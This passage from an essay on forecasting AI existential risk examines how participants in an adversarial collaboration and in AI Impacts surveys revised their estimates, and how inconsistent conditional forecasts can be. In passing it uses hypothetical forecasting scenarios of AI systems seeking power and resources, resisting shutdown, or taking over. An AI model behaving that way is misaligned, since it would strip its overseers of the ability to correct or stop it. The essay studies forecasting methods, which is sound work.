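Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason, and mentioned a public statement by most of the leading figures in the field, presumably the extinction statement of 30 May. A statement that frightened newspaper readers could reassure someone who was already frightened and had doubted that anyone would listen.

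Another participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. That is a correction, since the facts about those extinctions did not change in 2023. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as one, so this person may have been just as worried as before. The sixth gave no reason. From the numbers alone, we would have seen six people lower their estimates and could have explained the drops in many different ways.

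The sceptics provide a small check on the 2023 rise, because the researchers chose them for estimates they had given in 2022. In April 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, their median estimate for a slightly broader event than extinction was still 0.1%, and their highest was 3%. GPT-4 seems to have alarmed this group very little, but we can't generalise from eleven people chosen for being sceptical.

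Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and one about economic growth doesn't resolve until 2070, so the main comparison between stated and actual changes can't be made yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. If the Institute asks the same 22 people again, it can compare each new estimate with that person's 2023 forecasts.

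### Forecasting the later estimate

A researcher can also ask people to forecast an estimate instead of an event. Two questions in the table do this. Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the sceptics would learn most from the one about a change of mind among superforecasters, and the worried participants from the one about a change of mind among alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people treat such a change as a sign that new information has come out. This is sensible, but it makes the shared-history problem worse, because one person's error can then spread to everyone who trusts her.

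If we treat the median superforecaster of 2022, whose estimate was 0.38%, as a single person, she should give at most a 7.6% chance that her estimate will be 5% or more in 2030. On the superforecaster question, the median sceptic gave this a 5% chance, which is within the limit, while the worried group gave it a 30% chance, which is far above it. The worried group's forecast was still coherent, because they were forecasting somebody else's estimate and thought it was too low. If the superforecasters do reach 5%, the worried group will have predicted the correction of an error that the superforecasters could not coherently have expected.

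In May 2026, the price on the Manifold market about the next AI Impacts survey was 69%. Traders evidently expected the median for "extremely bad" outcomes to rise above 5%, though a rise to 6% would be enough. They were predicting the direction of a change, which the rule allows people to foresee. Testing the rule would require a market on the size of the change in the mean, preferably with the same people answering both surveys.

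The price also reflected a dispute over which survey counted. One trader bet against a rise partly because the "next" survey might have been the 2023 one, which had a median of exactly 5%. In March 2026 the market's creator chose the 2024 survey, so traders were then guessing at answers that researchers had given in December 2024 but AI Impacts had not yet published. The median that doubled to 10% in that survey came from the separate question about extinction and disempowerment, so it doesn't decide this market.

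### Can people predict their own reactions?

All these designs assume that people's conditional estimates mean something, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Carlsmith's person said 20% because she couldn't really picture GPT-6. Participants in the adversarial collaboration had similar trouble. One wrote that forecasting whether AI models would show a tendency to seek power and resources was "essentially meaningless" because everything depended on who was judging.

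The study's own estimates were also worryingly inconsistent. Its organisers asked the METR question twice in nearly identical words, once for a ten-minute answer and once for one that took about an hour. The sceptics' median estimate if the finding appeared was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the slow one. The worried group's median if it did not appear was 12% in one version and 22.8% in the other, a difference about as large as Yael's whole range.

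Answers were even less consistent on a question about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The worried group's median estimate, if this happened, was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the slow one. They started at about 25%, so the same kind of disaster raised their estimate in one version and lowered it in the other. The wording may explain some of this, but a researcher who had recorded only one of the two answers could have misjudged the direction in which people ought to move.

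People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If the question is about a system that resists being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture something that barely meets the definition. They would then give different conditional estimates even if they would react identically to any particular event.

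These problems limit what we can conclude about one person, but they matter less when we compare many people. If some guess too high and others too low, their errors will tend to cancel out. A mistake that most people make in the same direction won't cancel, but it is one of the things we want to find. If nearly everyone who said 20% ends up at 50% when the event happens, and no other important news came with it, then something was wrong with either the 20% or the 50%, though we can't tell which from the record.

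Asking people afterwards whether the evidence changed their minds is no substitute. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations this question. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said they had not, and about 41% gave answers that the study classed as complicated. One person in the last group objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

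Better questions would remove some of the noise. A researcher could describe each event in enough detail that everyone pictures roughly the same thing, allow an hour for the answer, and ask again a few weeks later to see how much the answer changes. She should also include a comparison group that gives an overall estimate at the start but no conditional ones, because a person who has written down a conditional estimate of 20% may feel obliged to stay near it if the event happens.
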